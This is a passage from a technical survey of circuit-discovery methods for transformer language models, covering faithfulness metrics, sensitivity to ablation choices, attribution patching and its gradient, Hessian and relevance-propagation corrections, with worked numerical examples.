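Published scores are not always on the same scale. Wang and colleagues and Haklay and colleagues divide by the full model's metric without subtracting $m(\varnothing)$, which gives $3.3/4.0 = 0.825$ in the worked example. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, report a circuit's *necessity*, the share of the metric lost when they ablate the circuit. In the worked example, necessity is $(4.0 - 1.9)/4.0 = 0.525$, whereas one minus completeness is 0.6. The two are equal only when the fully ablated model's metric is zero.

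### Scoring a method across circuit sizes

Faithfulness depends on the size of the circuit, so comparing two methods at a single size can be misleading. Mueller and colleagues instead build a series of circuits $C_k$, where $k$ is now the proportion of the model's edges that the circuit keeps, and summarise the resulting faithfulness curve $f(C_k)$ with two areas:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

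The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line $f = 1$, and 0 is best.

| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness $f$ | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 (CPR) |
| Distance from 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 (CMD) |

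This example gives four equally spaced sizes equal weight. The benchmark uses the trapezoidal rule, which gives the end points half weight and would produce 0.87 and 0.27.

The third circuit overshoots the full model, scoring 20% further above the fully ablated baseline. This can happen when a circuit leaves out units that reduce the model's preference for the correct answer, such as GPT-2 small's negative name movers. Overshoot improves the CPR score because CPR measures how well the circuits perform the task, and a strong circuit at one size can make up for a weak one at another. It worsens the CMD score because a circuit that outperforms the model doesn't represent it accurately. Mueller and colleagues therefore select units by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. Overshoot can be extreme, with one method reaching a CPR of 3.20 on the IOI task in Gemma 2 2B.

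Both areas mostly reflect the faithfulness of large circuits. The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, but half of the weight falls on sizes between 50% and 100%, and only a hundredth falls on sizes below 1%. A method whose circuits had zero faithfulness at every size up to 50% would still get a CPR of 0.25, about what random circuits score. The faithfulness curve itself is more informative about small circuits than either area.

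Comparing circuits made of different units also requires a common measure of size. Mueller and colleagues count a node as all of its outgoing edges, and one of the $d$ coordinates of a node's output as $1/d$ of those edges. This puts circuits made of whole nodes at a disadvantage, because each node counts as many edges.

### The subject-verb agreement task

The standard test for circuits of learned features is subject-verb agreement. Marks and colleagues adapted it from data by Finlayson and colleagues (2021), and later work on neurons and learned features, including *RelP* (2025), has reused it. The test has four sentence templates, and each prompt is paired with a counterfactual that changes only the grammatical number of the relevant noun, and therefore the correct verb form.

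| Template | Prompt | Verb | Counterfactual | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | The parent | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

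The metric is the logit difference between the two verb forms. In the last two templates, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, so the model can't rely on agreeing with the nearest noun. The fixed templates also keep each word's function at the same position, so researchers can average scores at each position across prompts.

In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues recovered most of the metric with fewer than 100 nodes when the nodes were learned features and SAE errors, but they needed about 1,500 neurons to recover half of it. They acknowledge that this comparison overstates the advantage of learned features, because an error node is a whole vector and carries far more information than one neuron can. Their "neurons" also included coordinates of the MLP output. In a larger model, Arora and colleagues needed about a hundred times fewer units when they used the entries of $h$ instead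 of those coordinates.

A circuit small enough for people to read may explain little of the behaviour. For the relative-clause template, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained, so they could label each one by hand. That circuit had a faithfulness of 0.21.

Yao and colleagues used the task to track circuits during training. They defined a circuit's sufficiency as how far the prediction moves towards the other verb when the circuit's activations are swapped between the singular and plural prompts. They took the smallest top-$k$ set of neurons at the subject with at least 50% necessity and 50% sufficiency. In Pythia-1B this set shrank from 42 neurons at training step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, while accuracy stayed broadly stable. A sparse circuit from the final model also worked on natural sentences from WikiText, so at least some results from the templates carry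 over to ordinary text.

### How evaluation choices change the score

The fullest early study of this problem is by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. They then re-tested Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, which had originally recovered 87% of the logit difference under mean ablation of nodes, with the circuit's heads left intact only at specified token positions. Scores were lower when they used resample ablation instead of mean ablation, and also when they ignored the token positions. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% when they kept the specified positions. Some combinations of choices gave scores below zero.

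The order of averaging and dividing also mattered. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.3, averaging before dividing gives $3.3/4.1$, or 80%. Dividing first gives 75% and 300%, which average 188%. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in the IOI data, where a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Even the scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

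Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. One of their examples is a tiny transformer compiled to output the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. This edge appears unnecessary under resample ablation, which leaves the position information unchanged, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. Three discovery methods based on resampling had seemed to fail on this model because earlier researchers had defined the true circuit by zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues redefined the circuit by resampling, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

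Later work has confirmed this sensitivity to the ablation method in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* evaluates circuits with counterfactual ablation. On a task of completing Python documentation, switching to mean ablation reduced the accuracy of two circuits, in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, to 0.00, while a circuit in Llama 3.2 1B still scored 0.92. Circuits that stayed accurate after the switch generally contained most of the model's edges, which fits the earlier evidence that the ablation method matters more when the experimenter replaces more of the model.

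Counterfactual ablation is often the easiest test to pass, because it preserves everything the two prompts share. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that good scores were much easier to get with activation patching than with mean ablation, but that the resulting circuits were unsatisfying.

The choice between nodes and edges can make an even larger difference. Many evaluations keep every outgoing connection of any node in the circuit, even if the discovery method selected only one of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised circuit accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. Miller and colleagues had found higher scores for edges, so testing edges doesn't always give lower scores than testing nodes. Both studies recommend testing a circuit defined by its edges on those edges.

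The score also depends on the metric and on how faithfulness is defined from it. Bayat Makou and colleagues define faithfulness as a divergence between the output distributions of the model and the circuit, so 0 is best. Haklay and colleagues add *hard faithfulness*, which measures whether the circuit and the model predict the same token. A circuit can preserve the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" perfectly while lowering both logits so much that some other word becomes the top prediction. Hard faithfulness would detect this change, unlike the usual ratio.

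### Why a faithful circuit can have wrong unit scores

Faithfulness depends only on which units are in the circuit. Suppose three units have true effects of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, and a method scores them 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1. The first score is ten times too small and the top two units are in the wrong order, but a two-unit circuit would still contain the right units, so it would be as faithful as one chosen with perfect scores. Testing circuits of many sizes makes the order of the units matter more, but the magnitude of their scores still doesn't matter.

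Selection errors can also go unnoticed. Adding irrelevant units to a circuit does not lower its faithfulness. If one unit adds 0.5 to the metric and another subtracts 0.5, leaving out both has no net effect, provided their contributions are independent. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) gives a possible example from Llama 3B. Under zero ablation, a comparison set of heads was more faithful than the proposed circuit on several languages, but removing the comparison set did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper's explanation is that high faithfulness can reflect redundancy or the removal of interfering heads.

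Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared scores from a gradient-based estimate called EAP-IG and from relevance patching (RelP) over six tasks and five models. On the same prompts, the two methods' scores for attention heads and MLP blocks had an average rank correlation of 0.36. For a given task, the two methods' circuits shared 23% of their combined components, or 16% when the units were neurons. By comparison, EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56% of their components. Yet for most tasks, removing either method's circuit hurt accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size. If both methods estimate the same patching effects, their rankings can't both be accurate, but removing whole circuits doesn't show which one is wrong.

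Accurate scores for individual units do not guarantee a faithful circuit. Mueller and colleagues ranked edges by their exact patching effects on the IOI task. The resulting circuits had a CMD (circuit-model distance, where lower is better) of 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen 2.5 0.5B. EAP-IG, which only approximates these effects, achieved 0.02 in the Qwen model. They used fewer prompts for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. Interactions between edges may also contribute.

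## Estimating causal effects from gradients

Activation patching needs a separate run for every unit. Attribution patching avoids this by assuming that the metric changes in proportion to each activation. Let $\delta = u(x') - u(x)$ be the change that patching makes to unit $u$. A Taylor expansion around the original run gives

$$m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(u = u(x) + \delta)\big) = m(x) + \nabla_u m \cdot \delta + \text{terms of order } \delta^2 \text{ and above}$$

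Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term as its estimate of the unit's effect:

$$\hat{\Delta}_u = \nabla_u m \cdot \big(u(x') - u(x)\big)$$

If the gradient at a neuron is 0.5 and its activation falls from 4 to 1, the estimated effect is $0.5 \times (-3) = -1.5$.

The method uses one forward pass on each of the two prompts to get the activations, and one backward pass from the metric to get the gradient for every unit. The compute per prompt pair therefore hardly depends on the number of units. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron-position pairs in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a 1,024-token prompt. The method can score all of them in those three passes.

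Taking the gradient on the original prompt estimates the noising effect. Nanda, who introduced the method, took it on the counterfactual prompt, which estimates the denoising effect. In either direction, scores add within a layer, so an MLP's score is the sum of its neurons' scores. Scores do not add across layers, because changing an early unit also changes later ones.

Nanda expected the approximation to work well for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, and badly for the whole residual stream. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) later measured its median error on Pythia-410M as 4.1% for attention heads and 45.4% for the residual stream. For MLP units, the median error was 4.3% after the nonlinearity $\sigma$ (the neurons, or entries of $h$) but 35.2% before it, where the estimate treats $\sigma$ itself as linear.

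### Saturation and cancellation

A linear estimate fails when the metric is flat at the starting point. Suppose the metric is $\min(a, 1)$ and patching moves $a$ from 3 to 0. The slope at $a = 3$ is zero, so the estimate is 0, but the true effect is $\min(0,1) - \min(3,1) = -1$. If patching instead moves $a$ from 0 to 3, the slope at $a = 0$ is 1 and the estimate is 3, three times the true effect of 1.

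Attention saturates in the same way. When a head already places nearly all its attention on one token, a slight change to its query has almost no effect, but a new query could redirect the head completely. Kramár and colleagues found that many of the units that attribution patching wrongly ranked low in Pythia-12B were queries and keys in saturated heads.

Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights $A$ exactly for each patched query or key, and uses the gradient only for what happens afterwards. For a query $q$, the estimate becomes

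$$\hat{\Delta}_q = \big(A(q(x')) - A(q(x))\big) \cdot \nabla_A m$$

Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two more forward passes.

AtP\* also addresses cancellation, where a unit's direct and indirect effects nearly offset each other, so a small error in either can cause a large relative error in the total. Suppose a unit directly raises the metric by 1.00 but lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

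The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, blocking the gradient through one layer's output each time. It then combines the resulting estimates $\hat{\Delta}_u^{(\ell)}$:

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat{\Delta}_u^{(\ell)}\big|$$

Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves 1.00, blocking the unit's own layer leaves 0, and blocking any of the other ten leaves 0.01. The score is $1.10/11 = 0.10$. It matches the true effect only by coincidence, but the unit no longer looks negligible. Because the score uses absolute values, it no longer shows whether the unit helps or harms the answer.

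Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts. Kramár and colleagues recommend full AtP\* for a single prompt pair. For a dataset, they recommend the attention fix alone for attention units and plain attribution patching for neurons.

They intend these estimates as a first screening, after which the experimenter patches the units one by one, starting with the largest estimated effect. One exact run is enough to expose a false positive, but a false negative may rank so low that it is never patched. To limit this risk, they patch random subsets of the low-ranked units and compare the average effect of subsets that contain a given unit with that of subsets that do not. If effects roughly add up, this gives an upper confidence bound on the largest effect the screening missed. Their experiments tested how quickly the method finds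 the most important units, not whether the estimated magnitudes are accurate.

### Integrated gradients for internal units

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients (IG) in 2017. IG replaces the gradient at one point with the average gradient along a path. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a remedy for saturation. In the example above, as $a$ falls from 3 to 0, the slope is 0 for the first two thirds of the path and 1 for the last third. The average slope is 1/3, and multiplying it by the change of −3 gives the correct effect, −1.

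The original method scores inputs, which an experimenter can move freely along a straight line. Internal units depend on the inputs and on each other, so there are several ways to extend the method to them. Let $z_\alpha$ be the input embeddings at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the original prompt to the counterfactual one. Three common versions are

$$\text{IG-activations} = \delta \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_u m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(u = u(x) + \alpha\delta)\big)\, d\alpha$$

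$$\text{IG-inputs} = \delta \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_u m(z_\alpha)\, d\alpha, \qquad \text{conductance} = \int_0^1 \nabla_u m(z_\alpha) \cdot \frac{du(z_\alpha)}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

IG-activations, which Arora and colleagues used to compare neurons and learned features, varies the unit's own activation. IG-inputs varies the input, averages the gradient at the unit, and multiplies the average by the unit's total change. Conductance, from *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018), also varies the input, but multiplies the gradient at each step by the unit's change during that step. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (2022) shows that conductance is also a path method that follows the hidden activations' path as the input changes.

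These versions can give different scores even in a tiny model. Suppose the model has two units, $u = t$ and $v = t^2$, where $t$ is the input, and the metric is $m = uv$. When $t$ falls from 1 to 0, the metric also falls from 1 to 0.

| Method | Score for $u$ | Score for $v$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Attribution patching | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| IG-activations, one unit at a time | −1 | −1 | −2 |
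| IG-inputs | −0.33 | −0.50 | −0.83 |
| Conductance | −0.33 | −0.67 | −1 |

Both units are necessary here, so patching either one removes the whole metric. Conductance instead divides the total change of −1 between them. Conductance and activation patching measure different things, so they can disagree without either being wrong. IG-inputs matches neither the individual effects nor the total, because it ignores that $v$ changes faster near the start of the path. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) calls conductance the correct extension of integrated gradients to internal variables. But it finds that conductance and IG-inputs agree strongly on the MIB benchmark, which suggests that activations in real transformers change at a fairly steady rate along the path.

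When IG-activations moves one unit at a time, the integral equals the exact patching effect, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. This has little practical use, because approximating the integral takes several forward and backward passes per unit, while activation patching computes the exact effect in one forward pass. With ten steps for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and Wang count 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task. Moving all the units together takes only ten backward passes, but the scores then include interactions between units and no longer estimate their separate effects.

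### Attribution for edges

Attribution patching can also score the connections between units. The residual stream is a sum, so the output of unit $i$ enters the input $z_j$ of a later unit $j$ as a separate term, apart from the rescaling by normalisation. Patching an edge replaces only that term in that input. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect as

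$$\hat{\Delta}_{i \to j} = \big(u_i(x') - u_i(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_j}$$

The gradient at $z_j$ measures only the influence that passes through unit $j$. This method, edge attribution patching (EAP), still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges when the nodes are attention heads and MLPs. Zhang and Wang scored all of them with EAP on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds.

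Syed and colleagues found that pruning the lowest-scoring edges recovered circuits better than earlier automated methods, but Bayat Makou and colleagues later got much better circuits from exact edge patching on a copying task. EAP also inherits the saturation problem. EAP-IG addresses this by averaging the gradients over several interpolated runs, and took 4.9 seconds in the same test. Zhang, Dong and colleagues published another variant aimed at saturation, EAP-GP, in 2025.

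### Second-order corrections

Zhang and Wang analyse the terms that attribution patching leaves out. Its error is

$$\Delta_u - \hat{\Delta}_u = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad H = \nabla_u^2 m$$

The Hessian $H$, a matrix of second derivatives, describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. The remainder $\Phi$ contains all terms beyond second order. If $H$ changes at a rate of at most $L_3$ along the path, then $|\Phi(\delta)| \le L_3 \lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$, so for small patches the Hessian term dominates $\Phi$. For example, if the metric is $a^2$ and $a$ moves from 3 to 1, attribution patching estimates an effect of $6 \times (-2) = -12$. The Hessian term adds $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times (-2)^2 = 4$, giving the exact effect of $-8$.

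A program can compute the correction without building $H$. It takes the dot product of the gradient with $\delta$, then differentiates the result to get the *Hessian-vector product* $H\delta$.

Zhang and Wang tested a correction based only on the curvature of the patched unit's own activation function, which is much easier to compute than the curvature of the whole downstream network. On MLP units before the nonlinearity, this correction produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. The downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two had almost no correlation ($r = 0.04$). They conclude that earlier repairs such as AtP\* are incomplete because they address only local nonlinearities. AtP\* still helped in a comparison on Pythia-410M, where it reduced the error on attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, while the Hessian correction reduced it to 1.0%.

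The same calculation gives a warning sign, the *reliability score*:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}_u|}$$

The score is the size of the correction relative to the original estimate. A score of 0.1 means the correction would change the estimate by 10%, and a score above 1 means it could reverse the estimate's sign. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the units whose estimates were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all units, and only 36% of those had errors that large. The score was least reliable for the smallest patches.

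Zhang and Wang propose screening all units with attribution patching, flagging those with high scores, and correcting only the flagged ones. On the IOI task with GPT-2 small, this achieved 97% of the benefit of correcting every head with 28% of the compute. However, computing $\tilde{R}$ already involves computing the single-step correction, so flagging mainly saves work when the next step takes more compute, as exact patching does.

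Attention head L4H11 (layer 4, head 11), part of the known IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, shows how much a correction can matter. Activation patching gave it an effect of 0.765 and ranked it 7th of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a circuit of the top 20 heads would have left it out. Its reliability score was 1.32, far above the threshold. The Hessian correction raised the estimate to 0.404, still only about half of the true effect, but this moved the head up to 12th, high enough to be selected. The corrected top 20 contained all 20 of the heads that activation patching ranked highest, up from 19 before correction. Rankings over all heads hardly changed, so the benefit was concentrated near the cut-off.

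### When the correction fails

A single correction can overshoot if the patch is large. Zhang and Wang therefore divide the patch into $K$ equal steps and recompute both the gradient and the Hessian term at each one:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{multi}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\nabla_u m(u_{k-1}) \cdot \frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\top} H(u_{k-1})\,\delta\right], \qquad u_{k-1} = u(x) + \frac{k-1}{K}\,\delta$$

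For a smooth metric, the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$. The saturated example $\min(a,1)$ has a sharp corner, so this bound does not apply to it. A single step from 3 to 0 still gives 0, because the second derivative at 3 is also zero. Five steps give −0.6 and ten give −0.9, approaching the true effect of −1.

The table shows results for attention heads. The error is the average absolute error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last column shows GIM, a method that changes how gradients pass through attention.

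| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 34.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 30.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | 71.4 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps nearly eliminated the error on the IOI task but barely reduced it on factual recall. On Pythia-410M's IOI task, a single step more than doubled the error, and five steps brought it only slightly below that of plain attribution patching. These errors on the most important heads are far larger than the median error of about 4% over all heads, so a method can be accurate for typical heads but inaccurate for those a circuit should contain.

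More steps may not solve the problem on factual recall. IG-activations, applied to one head at a time with ten steps, had an error of 40.6% on the Gemma task, almost the same as the five-step correction. On Pythia-410M's IOI task, its error was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with thirty-five. In theory, both methods converge on the exact patching effect as the number of steps grows, so errors this large and stable suggest another cause, perhaps a mismatch between how the study computed the estimates and how it measured the true effects.

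The choice of counterfactual may also matter. The IOI prompts swapped names, while the factual prompts replaced the token at position 3 with a random one. When Zhang and Wang used matched factual prompts instead, replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", the correction reduced the average error by 54% in GPT-2 small and 59% in Pythia-410M. That average covers all heads, so it doesn't show whether the estimates of the largest effects also became more accurate.

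Attribution patching was much more accurate for learned features than for the whole residual stream vector. On the IOI task, its scores for about 2,500 residual stream SAE features in each of two GPT-2 small layers had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with activation patching. The Hessian correction still removed more than 80% of the small remaining error. The linear estimate probably worked so much better for features because each patch moved the residual stream along only one feature's direction.

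### Attention self-repair and GIM

Attribution patching and its Hessian correction estimate the effect of changing one unit alone. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) propose Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) to estimate the effect of changing several interacting units together.

The main example from Edin and colleagues is an effect they call *attention self-repair*. An attention head computes a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. Suppose the weights on three tokens are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the tokens' values are 1, 1 and 0, so the head outputs 1. Removing the first token's score moves its weight to the second token, and the output stays at 1. Removing both the first and second scores moves all the weight to the third token, and the output falls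 to 0.

It also makes gradients vanish. If $s_k$ is the weight on token $k$ and $g_k$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight, then the gradient with respect to the score $a_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

When the heavily weighted tokens contribute similar information, the differences $g_j - g_k$ between them are close to zero. The other tokens have different values of $g_k$ but almost no weight, so the sum is small.

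GIM leaves the forward pass unchanged but recomputes softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which spreads the weights more evenly. Suppose the values are the same as before and the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. The gradient for the first token's score is proportional to the product of the first and third weights, which is 0.005. At GIM's temperature of 2, the weights become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the product rises to 0.031. The higher temperature keeps the gradient from vanishing, but it does not give the exact joint effect. Edin and colleagues developed the rule by experiment and chose the temperature from results on Gemma 2 2B.

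GIM makes two further changes, and RelP uses similar ones. It holds the scale factor in layer normalisation fixed, so that shrinking one component does not seem to strengthen the others. It also halves the gradient where two activations are multiplied. For example, if a query is $4X$ and a key is $5X$, their product falls by 180 when $X$ goes from 3 to 0. The ordinary gradient estimate is 360, because it counts the whole change twice, once for the query and once for the key.

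The softmax change appears to contribute least of the three. Edin and colleagues tested this by scoring input tokens and measuring how much the prediction changed when they removed the important ones. With Llama 3.2 1B on a question-answering dataset, full GIM scored 0.69. It scored 0.68 without the softmax change, 0.45 without the halving and 0.36 without the fixed normalisation. They used input tokens to save computation, so the relative contributions could be different for circuits.

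GIM had the highest average CPR of the methods that Edin and colleagues could run on every MIB task, but in Zhang and Wang's tests it was less accurate for individual heads than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. These results are compatible because GIM assigns credit to both of two units when either is enough to produce an answer, although patching one alone has no effect. This lowers its agreement with patching but makes the circuit less likely to omit both units. AtP\* is instead designed to estimate the effect of patching one unit alone, so its attention fix calculates how softmax responds when a single query or key changes.

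GIM did improve individual accuracy for attention heads in the Pythia-410M comparison that also included AtP\*, reducing the error from 4.4% to 2.6%. That comparison was not limited to the five largest effects, which may explain why the result differed. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that their softmax rule assumes a change always affects all the interacting attention scores, which will not be true of every unit or prompt.

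### Correcting estimates with a few exact measurements

Second-order corrections can take longer than the exact patching they are meant to replace. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) timed both on the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B. Applying a four-step correction to 256 neurons in one layer took about 132 seconds on each task. Exact patching of all 14,336 neurons in that layer took 125 seconds on IOI prompts and 53 seconds on factual prompts.

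The cost is high because each neuron needs its own Hessian-vector product. Zhang and Wang had described reading every unit's correction from a single product, which is much cheaper. But if $\delta$ contains the changes to all units at once, the part of the result belonging to unit $i$ is

$$\delta_i^{\top}(H\delta)_i = \delta_i^{\top} H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \sum_{j \ne i} \delta_i^{\top} H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

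Only the first term comes from patching unit $i$ alone. The other terms describe interactions between unit $i$ and units that this patch does not change directly.

Guided-AP, a 2026 method, uses exact patching to estimate and correct the errors in attribution patching. On a single prompt, it makes 256 exact measurements per layer. It uses 64 of them to calculate the errors for a sample of neurons with both large and small estimated effects, then corrects the estimate for every unmeasured neuron by the median error. It uses the other 192 on the neurons with the largest estimates, and replaces those estimates with the exact effects. For example, if five sampled errors were 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, the correction would be the median, 0.02. Correcting by the mean, 0.096, would make most of the estimates worse.

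The correction works because errors on a given prompt often have the same sign. On Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same running time to exactly measure the effects of the neurons with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues based the correction on the neurons with the largest estimates, the error increased in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on two of the Gemma tasks.

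The correction improves the magnitudes of the scores more than their order, because adding the same number to every unmeasured score cannot change how those units rank against each other by signed score. Both Guided-AP and simple verification found nearly all of the ten largest effects. Patching the highest-scoring neurons exactly, without the correction, may therefore be enough for building a circuit.

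The error in a unit's estimated effect often recurs across prompts, so Guided-AP can learn a separate correction for each unit. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts, then used the average errors to correct the heads' average effects on 100 new prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models without any exact measurements on the new prompts. On the IOI task in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%. The procedure had measured heads on the prompts where their estimated effects were largest, and their errors there were probably not typical of other prompts. Zhang and colleagues project that, where the correction helped, it would have to be used on between about 500 and 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as the initial measurements required.

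## Relevance propagation

Relevance patching (RelP) is attribution patching with the gradient replaced by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 to measure how much each pixel contributed to an image classifier's prediction. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to transformers. It scored attention heads by stopping the backward calculation partway through the model instead of continuing to the input.

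### Relevance in linear layers

LRP starts by giving the output a *relevance* equal to the metric. It then works backwards through the network, and at each step a rule divides a unit's relevance among the units that feed into it. In a linear layer, unit $j$ computes $z_j = \sum_i W_{ji}\,a_i + b_j$. The standard $\varepsilon$-rule gives each input a share in proportion to its contribution:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}\,a_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j$$

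The constant $\varepsilon$ is tiny and has the same sign as $z_j$, which prevents division by zero. Suppose two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to a unit, giving it a value of 4, and the unit's relevance is 2. The inputs then receive relevances of 3 and −1, which add up to 2. Keeping the total relevance the same is called *conservation*. If every step conserves relevance, the scores at each layer add up to the metric.

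Any relevance can be written as an activation times a coefficient, $R_i = a_i\,\rho_i$. Substituting this into the rule and dropping $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\rho_i = \sum_j W_{ji}\,\rho_j$$

This is exactly how backpropagation passes a gradient through a linear layer, so the basic version of LRP differs from gradient times activation only at nonlinear operations. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, used this connection to identify layer normalisation and attention as the main reasons the ordinary gradient breaks conservation in a transformer.

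### Normalisation, activation functions and gates

Most of the rules for nonlinear operations are easy to implement. The program runs the forward pass as usual, but in the backward pass it *freezes* part of an operation, meaning it treats that part as a constant.

| Operation | Computation | Change to the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | $Wa$ | None |
| Normalisation | $x / n(x)$ | Freeze the divisor $n(x)$ |
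| Activation function | $z \cdot \phi(z)$ | Freeze the factor $\phi(z)$ |
| Gate | $g \cdot u$ | Halve the gradient to each factor |
| Attention | $\sum_k A_k v_k$ | Freeze the weights $A_k$, or treat the product as a gate |

Normalisation divides a vector by its own size, so doubling the vector doesn't change the result. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). If the metric is the first entry, 0.6, its gradient with respect to the original vector is (0.128, −0.096). Multiplying the gradient by the activations gives scores of 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to zero. Ali and colleagues call this "relevance collapse". In GPT-2, every path to the logits passes through a final normalisation, so the collapse affects the whole residual stream. Treating the divisor as a constant 5 when computing the gradient gives scores of 0.6 and 0, which add up to the metric.

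To test their rules, Ali and colleagues replaced all the words in a text with placeholders and restored them in order of relevance, measuring how quickly the right prediction returned. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, ordinary gradients scored 0.847 out of 1. Freezing normalisation raised the score to 0.907, freezing attention raised it to only 0.855, and freezing both raised it to 0.908. Freezing normalisation helped more than freezing attention on all nine datasets. However, these tests measured the relevance of inputs, not of internal units.

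An activation function has one input and one output, so the *identity rule* passes all of the output's relevance to the input. In the backward pass, this replaces the derivative $\sigma'(z)$ with the ratio $\sigma(z)/z$. For SiLU, the function $z \cdot \text{sigmoid}(z)$ used in Llama models, this is the same as treating the sigmoid as a constant. At $z = -1$, the output is −0.27, the derivative is 0.07 and the ratio is 0.27. Setting $z$ to 0 raises the output by 0.27, as the ratio predicts, whereas the derivative predicts a rise of 0.07. The ratio is exact for setting the input to zero, but it can be worse than the derivative for other changes. When $z$ goes from 2 to 1, the output falls by 1.03, while the derivative predicts a fall of 1.09 and the ratio a fall of 0.88.

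Llama and many other recent models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron's activation is a product:

$$h = s \cdot g \cdot u$$

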